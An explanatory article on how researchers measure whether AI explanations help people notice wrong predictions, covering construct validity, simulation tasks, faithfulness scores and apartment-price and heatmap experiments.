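# Measuring whether explanations help people detect wrong AI predictions

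## How a vague goal becomes a measurement

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research on making the outputs of AI systems intelligible. A model that flags a loan application as risky usually gives a verdict and perhaps a confidence score. An explanation is anything designers show with the verdict to help people make sense of it, such as the form entries that most influenced it, a similar past application, or a paragraph of reasons. Researchers hope explanations will serve several purposes. When a person makes the final decision, the most important is probably helping that person notice when the model is wrong.

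Stated as a finding, the goal becomes "this explanation helps users detect false predictions", which leaves open which users and errors are meant, what the explanation is compared with, and how detection is scored. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 20 of which relied on novices. A model may fail on a blurred scan, where anyone would hesitate, or on an ordinary one, and an explanation that exposes the first kind of failure may do nothing for the second. The comparison could be the same prediction without an explanation, no AI at all, or reasons written by a human expert. Scoring only the false predictions that users catch would give full marks to someone who rejects every prediction, including the correct ones.

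The claim that an explanation "helps users" can refer to many outcomes, and researchers measure different ones. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) has separate entries for trust, usefulness, task performance and reliance, and three more for how well users understand the system's outputs, the explanation and the model's behaviour. Its table lists 29 studies under trust and two under reliance.

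### The basic experiment

Most of the experiments follow the same basic design. A participant sees an input, such as a product review, and a model's prediction that the review is fake. Some participants also see an explanation, while a control group does not. Each participant then accepts the prediction, rejects it or gives their own answer. Because the researcher knows the true answer, they can count how often participants accept correct predictions, accept wrong ones, reject correct ones and reject wrong ones. Many of the field's behavioural measures are calculated from these four counts, including the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong predictions that participants accept.

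Studies differ mainly in when people see the model's answer. In a two-step design, people answer alone, then see the model's answer and may revise their own. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of their 22 studies; four showed the prediction from the start (a study can do both). *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) is a recent example in which operators judge whether someone is attacking a drone's systems. The researchers logged each operator's decision before and after the explanation interface. They measured understanding, the explanation's utility and trust separately, so an interface could score well on one and badly on another.

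Explanations come in several kinds. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Common methods are LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, and for text the result is usually a set of highlighted words. Example-based explanations show similar cases or a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that would have produced a different output. Concept-based methods such as TCAV use concepts a person would recognise, like "striped", instead of single pixels. Some models are simple enough that designers can show the model itself, as a short list of rules or a few weights. Explanations can also be written rationales, which language models have made easy to produce.

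For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then prompted a language model to explain a classifier's predictions in those terms. 166 participants rated these written explanations higher than highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and decision support. But persuasiveness is a questionable benefit when the goal is to catch mistakes, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong prediction does harm. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based and example-based explanations often increased reliance on predictions even when the predictions were incorrect. An explanation that matches the way shoppers think can also score well on all five ratings without being faithful,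 meaning that it accurately reflects what drove the output.

### From goal to conclusion

Suppose a marketplace wants shoppers to notice when its fake-review detector is wrong. To turn that goal into a published conclusion, a researcher has to choose a construct, an observable outcome, a task and a score, and can make a mistake at each step.

A construct is an abstract property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. Understanding, trust and the ability to tell good predictions from bad ones are different constructs, though all of them sound relevant to the marketplace. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that a user may trust an AI system more after an explanation without understanding how the system works. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, following it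 when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A researcher who chose to measure trust here would therefore not learn whether explanations help users detect wrong predictions.

The next step is operationalisation, which means choosing a concrete task and a countable outcome to stand for the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives a medical example of how this can go wrong. American health systems use models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and many of these models operationalise need for care as cost of care. But Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs because they had different access to care. When Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. The model could misjudge patients' needs even if it predicted their costs perfectly.

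*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes three explainable AI (XAI) experiments in which researchers varied how correct the explanations were. All three measured the accuracy of the human and the AI working together. That accuracy can fall because people understand the model less, trust it less, or rely on it differently, and measuring it alone does not show which of these happened.

The choice of task matters as much as the choice of outcome. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactual explanations that gave ranges of values increased reliance on the AI compared with no explanation when participants could see all the information about each case. When the researchers hid key features, the effect disappeared, and every group, including the control group, followed the AI in most scenarios and at similar rates. If the researchers had run only one version, their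 conclusion about the explanations would have depended on which one they chose.

The next step is to choose a score. In an invented example, an AI makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, 80 of them correct. Without explanations, users accept 60 of the correct predictions and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 70 right decisions. With explanations, they accept 72 correct predictions but reject only 8 wrong ones, so they make 80 right decisions. The explanations improved users' decisions overall but did not help them detect wrong predictions.

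Even a well-chosen score supports a conclusion only about particular people doing a particular task. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say researchers must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. They borrow a four-level scheme from political science: a background concept with all its loose meanings, a systematized concept with an explicit definition, the instruments, and the measurements they produce. The scheme separates two arguments that people tend to have at once, one about whether the definition captures what people wanted to measure and one about whether the instrument measures what the definition specifies. A shopper who thinks "understanding" should include knowing when to ignore the detector can join the first argument without knowing any statistics.

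### Why a procedure is not a definition

One way to avoid this problem is to define understanding as whatever the task measures. The physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where no one could measure it. In 1927 he answered that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). Psychologists eagerly adopted this idea. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, defined hunger operationally as the time since the last feeding.

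An operational definition is clear, and other laboratories can repeat the procedure it specifies. But if that procedure is the whole meaning of the concept, it is automatically valid, and there is no point in asking whether it measures the right thing. For example, people can achieve a low false acceptance rate by cautiously rejecting most predictions, and a laboratory that defined understanding as a low false acceptance rate could never discover that it had measured this caution instead.

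*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that a construct is more than any one procedure for measuring it, a view that still shapes the field. In the paper's example, a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not accept hours since feeding as the same thing, because after the same number of hours an animal that has been running about is hungrier than one that has been asleep. A construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of statements about how it relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. Validating a measure means deriving predictions from this network and checking whether they come true.

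They give the example of an imaginary test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might just as well measure academic ambition. They then add further imaginary results, in which X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which counts against ambition. No single correlation is conclusive, but the overall pattern fits anxiety, not academic ambition.

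The same reasoning applies to explanations. If a score reflects the ability to detect errors, it should rise after people learn where the model tends to fail, and it should not depend much on how suspicious they are by temperament. Cronbach and Meehl describe a test of reasoning about data on which scores depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item. A user's habit of clicking "reject" can distort an error-detection score in the same way. They also discuss tests of empathy in which a judge predicts how another person will fill in a questionnaire. Those scores depended on how the judge sees people in general, so they were poor evidence of insight into anyone in particular. Forward simulation, in which a person predicts what a model will output, has much the same structure, so its scores may be poor evidence of insight into a particular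 model.

When a prediction from the network fails, the measure may miss the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested the theory properly. For example, if a study finds no benefit from explanations, the score may have been too crude, explanations of that kind may not help, or the participants may never have read them.

Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a measurement as a measure of the intended construct. It is a property of the interpretation, not the instrument. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, the same count of rejected predictions may be good evidence of caution but poor evidence of understanding.

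### Seven kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as always a matter of degree. The examples here apply each aspect to explanations.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | If people who have never seen the model get full marks for understanding it, something is wrong. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct, and only that? | A test of error detection with nothing but glaring errors leaves out the subtle ones. |
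| Convergent | Do the scores agree with established measures of the same construct? | Users who catch more wrong predictions should also be better at describing when the model fails. |
| Discriminant | Do the scores track other constructs only as far as the constructs are related? | An "understanding" score that closely follows how much users like the interface may be measuring liking. |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict relevant things outside the measure? | Doctors with high scores should later correct more of the model's mistakes on the ward. |
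| Hypothesis | Do the scores support substantive hypotheses about the construct? | If misleading explanations impair error detection, scores should drop when researchers introduce them. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Vendors who compete on false acceptance may build interfaces that scare users away from good advice. |

Convergent validity is the easiest kind of validity to overrate, because two measures can agree when they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security.

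Discriminant validity can be hard to achieve in practice. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), participants rated explanations on five dimensions of quality, and a single underlying component accounted for 74.1% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers sensibly averaged the five ratings into one quality score. Such ratings would give little support to a claim that an explanation improved one dimension and left the rest unchanged, because the participants were mostly expressing one overall impression. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) checks for this problem by correlating several measures of faithfulness and readability, to see whether measures of the same construct agree and measures of different constructs do not.

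All of this requires some reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes reliability as a matter of random rather than systematic error. A reliable measure can therefore still be consistently wrong. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whose official effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, though his teaching had presumably not changed that much. Individual raters in the counterfactual study also agreed poorly with one another, but averages over many raters were steadier.

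### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

How close an experiment should come to real use depends partly on money. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers largely judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation.

The most demanding kind of evaluation is application-grounded, which tests explanations with real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. The researcher judges an explanation by its effect on the work, and Doshi-Velez and Kim name better identification of errors as one possible outcome. They also ask for a comparison with explanations that people have written for others doing the same task. An AI system's explanation might help more than no explanation and still help much less than one written by a colleague.

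Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task than the real decision. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or identify what change to the input would change the output. These studies are cheaper and easier to control, and most of what we know about explanations and error detection comes from them or similar studies. Researchers now often call the simplified task a proxy task, although Doshi-Velez and Kim used that phrase for the level of evaluation without people.

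Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. For example, a researcher might show that a new method produces models with fewer features, assuming that people find such models easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model being evaluated.

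To connect the levels, researchers would need evidence that success at a level that is easier to run predicts success at one that is harder to run. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and actual performance in the cells. Researchers could use it to work out which features of a task determine what kind of explanation it needs. But filling in a single cell takes an experiment in a real application, which the simplified tasks are meant to avoid.

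## Understanding as predicting what the model will do

Researchers often measure understanding with forward simulation, in which a person predicts what the model will output. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong, so if a fake-review detector calls a genuine review fake, the correct prediction is "fake". In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used tasks based on simulation to find out which kinds of complexity make rule-based models hardest for people to work with.

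Counterfactual simulation starts from a case the model has already decided. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking a person what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead edited the input themselves and asked the person to predict the new output, which is easier to run at scale. Studies of language models have since adopted this version.

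The argument for both tasks is that people who understand a system can predict what it will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a linear classifier, which people consider interpretable because they can remember how it works and apply that knowledge to any new case. An explanation of another model should give people rules they can use in the same way. Simulation also has a practical advantage, since liking an explanation does not by itself improve a person's score.

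But a test has to infer understanding from correct predictions, and people can predict a model's outputs without understanding its rule. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores it and gives the true answers will predict 90% of its outputs. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) also points out that replicating a process does not imply understanding it. It cites the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

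People who can predict a model's outputs may still be unable to tell which ones are wrong. Suppose a shopper learns that a fake-review detector treats any mention of family as a sign of a fake. They can predict many of its verdicts, but to tell which are wrong they also need some idea of which reviews are fake. In experiments on apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people could predict the outputs of a model with two features but could not correct its mistakes. Predicting the output is more useful for catching errors when people can judge the answer themselves. For example, someone who recognizes a husky in a photo and correctly predicts that the model will output "wolf" has also predicted an error.

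### Before and after an explanation

In several early simulation experiments, participants predicted the model's outputs for the same inputs the explanations were about. This was a basic flaw because many explanations include or imply the model's output, so participants could do well by reading it off the screen. LIME, for instance, fits a simple linear model to the real model's behaviour around one input, and its display can include the predicted probability.

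Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to prevent this. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's outputs for edited inputs, first without and then with explanations of its predictions for the original inputs. Correct and incorrect model predictions were equally common in the forward test, so a student who always guessed the true answer would score only 50%.

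The researchers collected 2,166 responses in 39 tests with 32 undergraduates. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the students saw four kinds of explanation:

- Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction when it holds.
- Prototype, which shows the most similar example from a stored set.
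- Decision Boundary, which shows a series of edits that would flip the prediction.
- Composite, which combines the other four.

LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the model's output on the income data by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20), from an average of 71%. Prototype explanations raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. Nothing else had a clear effect. Composite explanations included LIME's but raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points, so giving people more information did not clearly help.

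Even the two positive results call for some caution. Hase and Bansal grouped the responses first by type of data and then by type of test, which gave 20 estimates. If no explanation had any effect, about one of these would still be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Colin and colleagues also object that everyone made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so some of any improvement could come from practice.

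An explanation can be accurate and still not help, as one of the reviews shows. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't cover the edited version. The model's prediction changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct after students had seen explanations.

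The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". If people can tell which explanations help them, the students should have predicted better when they gave higher ratings. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that they did. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy somewhere between a fall of 2.9 points and a rise of 5.2. A modest relationship is therefore possible, but the result doesn't support the common practice of asking users which explanation is best.

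### Changing the model's mind

Fully simulating a model may be too hard for people. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) argued that a person might learn a few of the factors that influence a model's prediction without learning how all of them combine. Their 173 participants worked with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task on which people are right about 60% of the time and the models almost 90%. Participants first guessed the model's prediction, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in that prediction without changing the experience the review described. They could watch the confidence change as they typed. They saw explanations on 20 training reviews but not on 10 test reviews, which the researchers spread among the training reviews so that participants had less to remember.

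The table gives the results for a classifier built on BERT, a neural language model. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a reference input to the real one. The last two rows use explanations from a simple linear model that the researchers trained to imitate BERT.

| Explanation in training | Verdicts guessed correctly | Test verdicts flipped by editing | Average fall in confidence at test |
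|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Word weights from the imitator | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Word weights plus a list of its 40 strongest words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses, but participants who saw the list of words flipped more than twice as many test verdicts as the control group. Whether the list seems to help therefore depends on whether researchers measure simulation or editing.

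The editing score is less clearly a measure of understanding. About one in five edits used words from the list, and a person can insert a remembered word without knowing why it works. The score is also a poor measure of error detection, because participants had to push the model away from its verdict whether that verdict was right or wrong.

### Language models as explainers and as stand-ins for people

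Language models can explain their own answers in prose, but readers draw different conclusions from the same text, which makes simulation harder to score. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) narrows the task by asking people whether an explanation logically implies an answer to a related question. Simulation precision is the share of questions with an implied answer on which that answer matches the model's actual one. Questions with no implied answer are excluded, so an explanation lowers precision only when it implies an answer the model does not give.

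In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant dropped a correct prediction and wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous.

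Language models in the participants' role gained far more from the explanations than people did. A weaker model gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15. The models also agreed with the human participants on only about 60% of predictions, where guessing on yes-or-no questions would give about 50%. Models are much cheaper than people, but these results give little reason to treat them as substitutes.

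Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* how automated simulators can score well without using the explanations. Given only a task description and the class names, the simulators matched more than 70% of a classifier's outputs on several datasets, even though half of those outputs were errors. They were solving the task themselves and often making the same mistakes as the classifier. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 1", the best explanations only revealed which name belonged to which label. These explanations contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet they beat every real explanation method of the same kind.

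Poché and colleagues used fairly small simulators, but the same explanations can look good or bad depending on which model does the predicting. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour, using five simulators that ranged from Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

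### Scoring faithfulness without users

Most research on explanations involves no users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Researchers commonly compute a faithfulness score instead, assuming that people understand a model better when its explanations are faithful.

The most common faithfulness scores measure how a model's output changes when features are removed. In the deletion test, a researcher removes the features an explanation ranks as most important, one after another, and averages the model's score for its original prediction across these steps. The explanation counts as more faithful if this average is lower. To measure comprehensiveness, the researcher removes all the features the explanation selected at once and measures how far the score falls. The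 explanation counts as more faithful if the score falls further.

The deletion test and comprehensiveness can disagree about which explanation is better. In an invented example, a model gives a photo a score of 0.9 for "wolf". Removing the three patches that explanation A ranks highest, one at a time, lowers the score to 0.4, 0.35 and then 0.3. Doing the same for explanation B lowers it to 0.8, 0.5 and then 0.1. A does better on the deletion test because its average score is lower (0.35 against 0.47), but B does better on comprehensiveness because its total fall is larger (0.8 against 0.6). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines such reversals among scores that researchers already use.

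Even a single score depends on what replaces the removed part of the input. In a photo of a crow, painting a patch black may barely change the prediction, while filling it with noise might change it entirely. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of filler can change which explanation method scores best. Other scores avoid removal and measure how much the highlighted region overlaps with the region known to matter. They usually require artificial data, and a model may still have learned to use something other than the intended region.

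Colin and colleagues tested whether deletion scores predict how much explanations help people, in experiments with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. While studying the images, each group saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods, heatmaps unrelated to the model, or no heatmaps. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without heatmaps to get a utility score, so a score above 1 meant the heatmaps had helped.

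Explanations helped a good deal when a classifier was telling huskies from wolves by the background. In the last round, participants who had trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84% of its outputs, compared with 63% for those without heatmaps. Some explanation methods also helped with a leaf classifier. In the third task, the one most like error detection, participants had to learn when a standard image classifier would confuse kit foxes and red foxes, and no method helped.

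The deletion scores did not explain these differences. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which part of an image a model uses, but not which feature of that part matters. Knowing that the model uses the ears is little help if both kinds of fox have similar ears and the heatmap does not show which ear shape matters. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) also found, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, that computed scores correlated poorly with the accuracy of people and AI working together.

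These comparisons cannot show whether faithfulness itself matters, because attribution methods also differ in how cluttered their heatmaps look. A faithful heatmap might do badly because it is cluttered.

### Changing only the faithfulness

Baer, Zhang and colleagues removed this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by making the explanations themselves. They generated curves full of random bumps and added either a peak or a valley to each one at a random place. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that determined the classification, but participants had to work out what to look for there. To make a heatmap less faithful, the researchers slid it sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region, which left it looking much the same otherwise.

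Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps at one level of faithfulness. They predicted the AI's classification in 20 training trials, with feedback after each, and then in 20 test trials without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Faithfulness | Average accuracy in the test | Participants who described the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
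| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 14.8 points to a slight rise. The researchers found no further fall between 70% and 55%, and could rule out one of 10 points or more. They interpret these results as evidence of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which making the heatmap worse does not reduce accuracy any further.

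Accuracy may have levelled off simply because it was already close to chance. At 70% faithfulness, participants were only 4.4 points above guessing, so even a steady decline would have flattened out at lower faithfulness. In either case, raising a method's faithfulness from 55% to 70% in this task would have improved its score without noticeably helping anyone.

The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With fully faithful heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the test trials correctly, while many others stayed near chance. When faithfulness was 70% or 55%, nobody predicted more than 75% correctly. Fully faithful heatmaps seem to have made it possible to work out the rule, but many participants still missed it.

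Of the 23 participants who predicted well, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a different pattern and 2 described none. The nine may have learned to respond to the shape under the heatmap without forming a correct idea of what the AI was doing, which is the first gap in the argument for simulation. Or they may just have struggled to put an abstract pattern into words.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. At 55% faithfulness, where they barely did better than chance, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full faithfulness. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully faithful (0.28 to 0.43), but most of the correlations were close to zero at lower levels. This makes it hard to use ratings to find bad explanations, since the ratings were least informative when the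 explanations were bad.

The results suggest that a high computed faithfulness score is not enough to show that users will understand a model. They do not establish what score would be enough, because the percentages measure overlap with a known region, and nobody knows where LIME or Grad-CAM would fall on that scale when explaining a real model. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the less faithful heatmaps were merely useless or misleading.

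The artificial task makes the experiment informative about understanding because participants had no relevant knowledge to fall back on. People looking at photographs of animals can often recognise the animal and guess the model's output without using the explanation. But the rule was much simpler than those of most real models, and real explanations can go wrong in ways other than pointing slightly to one side. Buçinca and colleagues also found that results on simplified tasks may not carry over to actual decisions.

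The most important limitation for error detection is that the simulated AI was always right, so there were no wrong predictions to catch. Anyone who learned its rule also learned the correct answer. A real model might learn to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight the snow. The researchers propose varying the AI's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness separately, to find out whether people who see such a heatmap notice that the model's reasoning is flawed.

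## Understanding as noticing the model's mistakes

To test whether people who can predict a model also notice when it is wrong, researchers need a model that makes mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used one that was sometimes badly wrong about apartment prices. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of New York apartments, most with the model's help. The researchers preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

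"Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability" treats interpretability as a latent property that nobody can change or measure directly. A designer can change how many features a model uses, or whether users see its workings. A researcher can then observe how well people predict the model's outputs, whether they follow its predictions when that would help them, and whether they catch its mistakes. A design change might improve one of these outcomes and worsen another, so researchers need to measure each one separately.

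### The same predictions, presented four ways

The researchers built two linear models from sales on Manhattan's Upper West Side. One used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other model kept these numbers and added six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Each model explained 82% of the variation in selling prices. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, and these rounded predictions were the same for both models on every apartment in the study except one.

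Participants in four groups each worked with one of the two models, which was either visible, with its multipliers on the screen, or hidden, with only the names of its features shown. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Because the four groups saw the same predictions, differences between them should come from how the researchers presented the model.

Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants, all American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were paid a flat $2.50 regardless of accuracy. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each after estimating it, and were then tested on twelve new apartments without feedback. For each apartment in the test, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price.

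Ten of the test apartments had ordinary combinations of features. The researchers chose the other two to exploit the $350,000 the models added for every bathroom:

- A real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.2 million and the eight-feature model $1.1 million.
- An invented one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms squeezed into 726 square feet. Both models predicted $1.5 million.

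These two always came last, because people tend to trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

### One formula with two meanings

Call the model's prediction *m*, the participant's guess at that prediction *u_m*, and the participant's own estimate of the selling price *u_a*. The researchers used three measures:

- **Simulation error** is |*m* − *u_m*|. A smaller error means the participant predicted the model better.
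- **Deviation on ordinary apartments** is |*m* − *u_a*|. A smaller deviation means the participant followed the model more closely.
- **Deviation on overpriced apartments** is also |*m* − *u_a*|, but here a larger deviation counts as better, because the researchers take it as a sign that the participant noticed the mistake and corrected it.

Suppose the model predicts $1.2 million and a participant says $1 million. The $200,000 deviation counts as a failure to follow useful advice if the apartment is an ordinary one, but as a correction if it is the two-bathroom apartment. The formula doesn't include the true price, so the researcher has to decide beforehand for which apartments a deviation counts as a correction.

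The name of the construct is also debatable. The 2018 draft treated a small deviation from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments as a sign of trust. The version published in 2021 describes the same measure only as how closely people follow the model when doing so is beneficial. This more modest claim is easier to defend, since a person can stay close to a prediction without trusting the model that produced it.

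### Better at predicting the model, worse at correcting it

The table gives average results for the ten ordinary apartments in experiment 1. The last column compares participants' estimates with the true prices.

| Model shown | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Visible, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
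| Hidden, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Hidden, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers expected, the visible two-feature model was the easiest to predict. But participants clearly weren't doing the arithmetic, since applying the formula exactly would have put every guess within $50,000 of the rounded prediction. People who were shown the eight-feature formula made the worst guesses of any group.

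The researchers also expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. The average gap between people's predictions and the model's did not differ significantly ($155,000 against $151,000), although participants with the visible two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions. Every group would have made smaller errors by copying the model, whose average error on these apartments was under $185,000.

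For the three-bathroom apartment, participants who saw the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's $1.5 million. The other three groups with a model averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. Overall, people with a visible model corrected its prediction less than people with a hidden one (p = 0.003). The researchers had privately expected the opposite, but they did not preregister a direction because understanding a model might help people spot its mistakes or make them more willing to follow it.

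The surprising result on one apartment could have been a fluke, or participants might not have known Manhattan well enough to recognise an inflated price. In experiment 2, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore divided the prices by ten, which brought them close to typical American ones, and recruited 750 new participants. This time they preregistered the prediction that people would correct the model's mistakes less when they could see how it worked, and the results supported this. For the three-bathroom apartment, where the model now predicted $150,000, participants who could see how the two-feature model worked estimated $146,000 on average. The other groups with a model averaged between $122,000 and $136,000.

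On ordinary apartments, having any of the models reduced the average error by roughly $80,000 to $100,000 compared with having no model. But on both unusual apartments, people with a model gave higher estimates than people without one. For the two-bathroom apartment, which had a true price, their estimates were more accurate than the model's prediction but less accurate than those of people without a model, so they had corrected only part of the model's mistake. Whether such a model is worth having therefore depends on how often unusual apartments come up, which the researchers chose in this experiment.

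These results make it hard to justify a single interpretability score. People were best at simulating the visible two-feature model, but it made no clear difference to how closely they followed the predictions, and they did badly at correcting a large mistake. A researcher who measured only simulation would have recommended this model, even though it left people's estimates closest to a wildly inflated price.

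### Making an estimate before seeing the model

Deviation has another weakness, which is that it can't distinguish people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the model. Someone who thinks an apartment is worth $1 million and then sees a prediction of $1 million has a deviation of zero without having followed anything. For experiment 3, the researchers therefore used a two-step design and scored how far people revised their first estimates, with a standard measure from research on advice-taking:

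weight of advice = |*u₂* − *u₁*| / |*m* − *u₁*|

Here *u₁* is the participant's first estimate and *u₂* is the final one. A participant who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved half the distance to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 1 if the participant adopts the model's figure and 0 if they ignore it. The researchers left out cases where the first estimate equaled the prediction, because the denominator is then zero.

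The numerator of weight of advice ignores direction, so moving $100,000 away from the model produces the same weight as moving $100,000 towards it. The measure can also miss some of the model's influence, because it counts only changes made after the first estimate. In a trial run, participants made a first estimate, saw the model and revised, one apartment at a time. Those who could see the two-feature formula soon began making first estimates close to predictions they hadn't seen yet, probably because they had picked up the formula and begun using it themselves.

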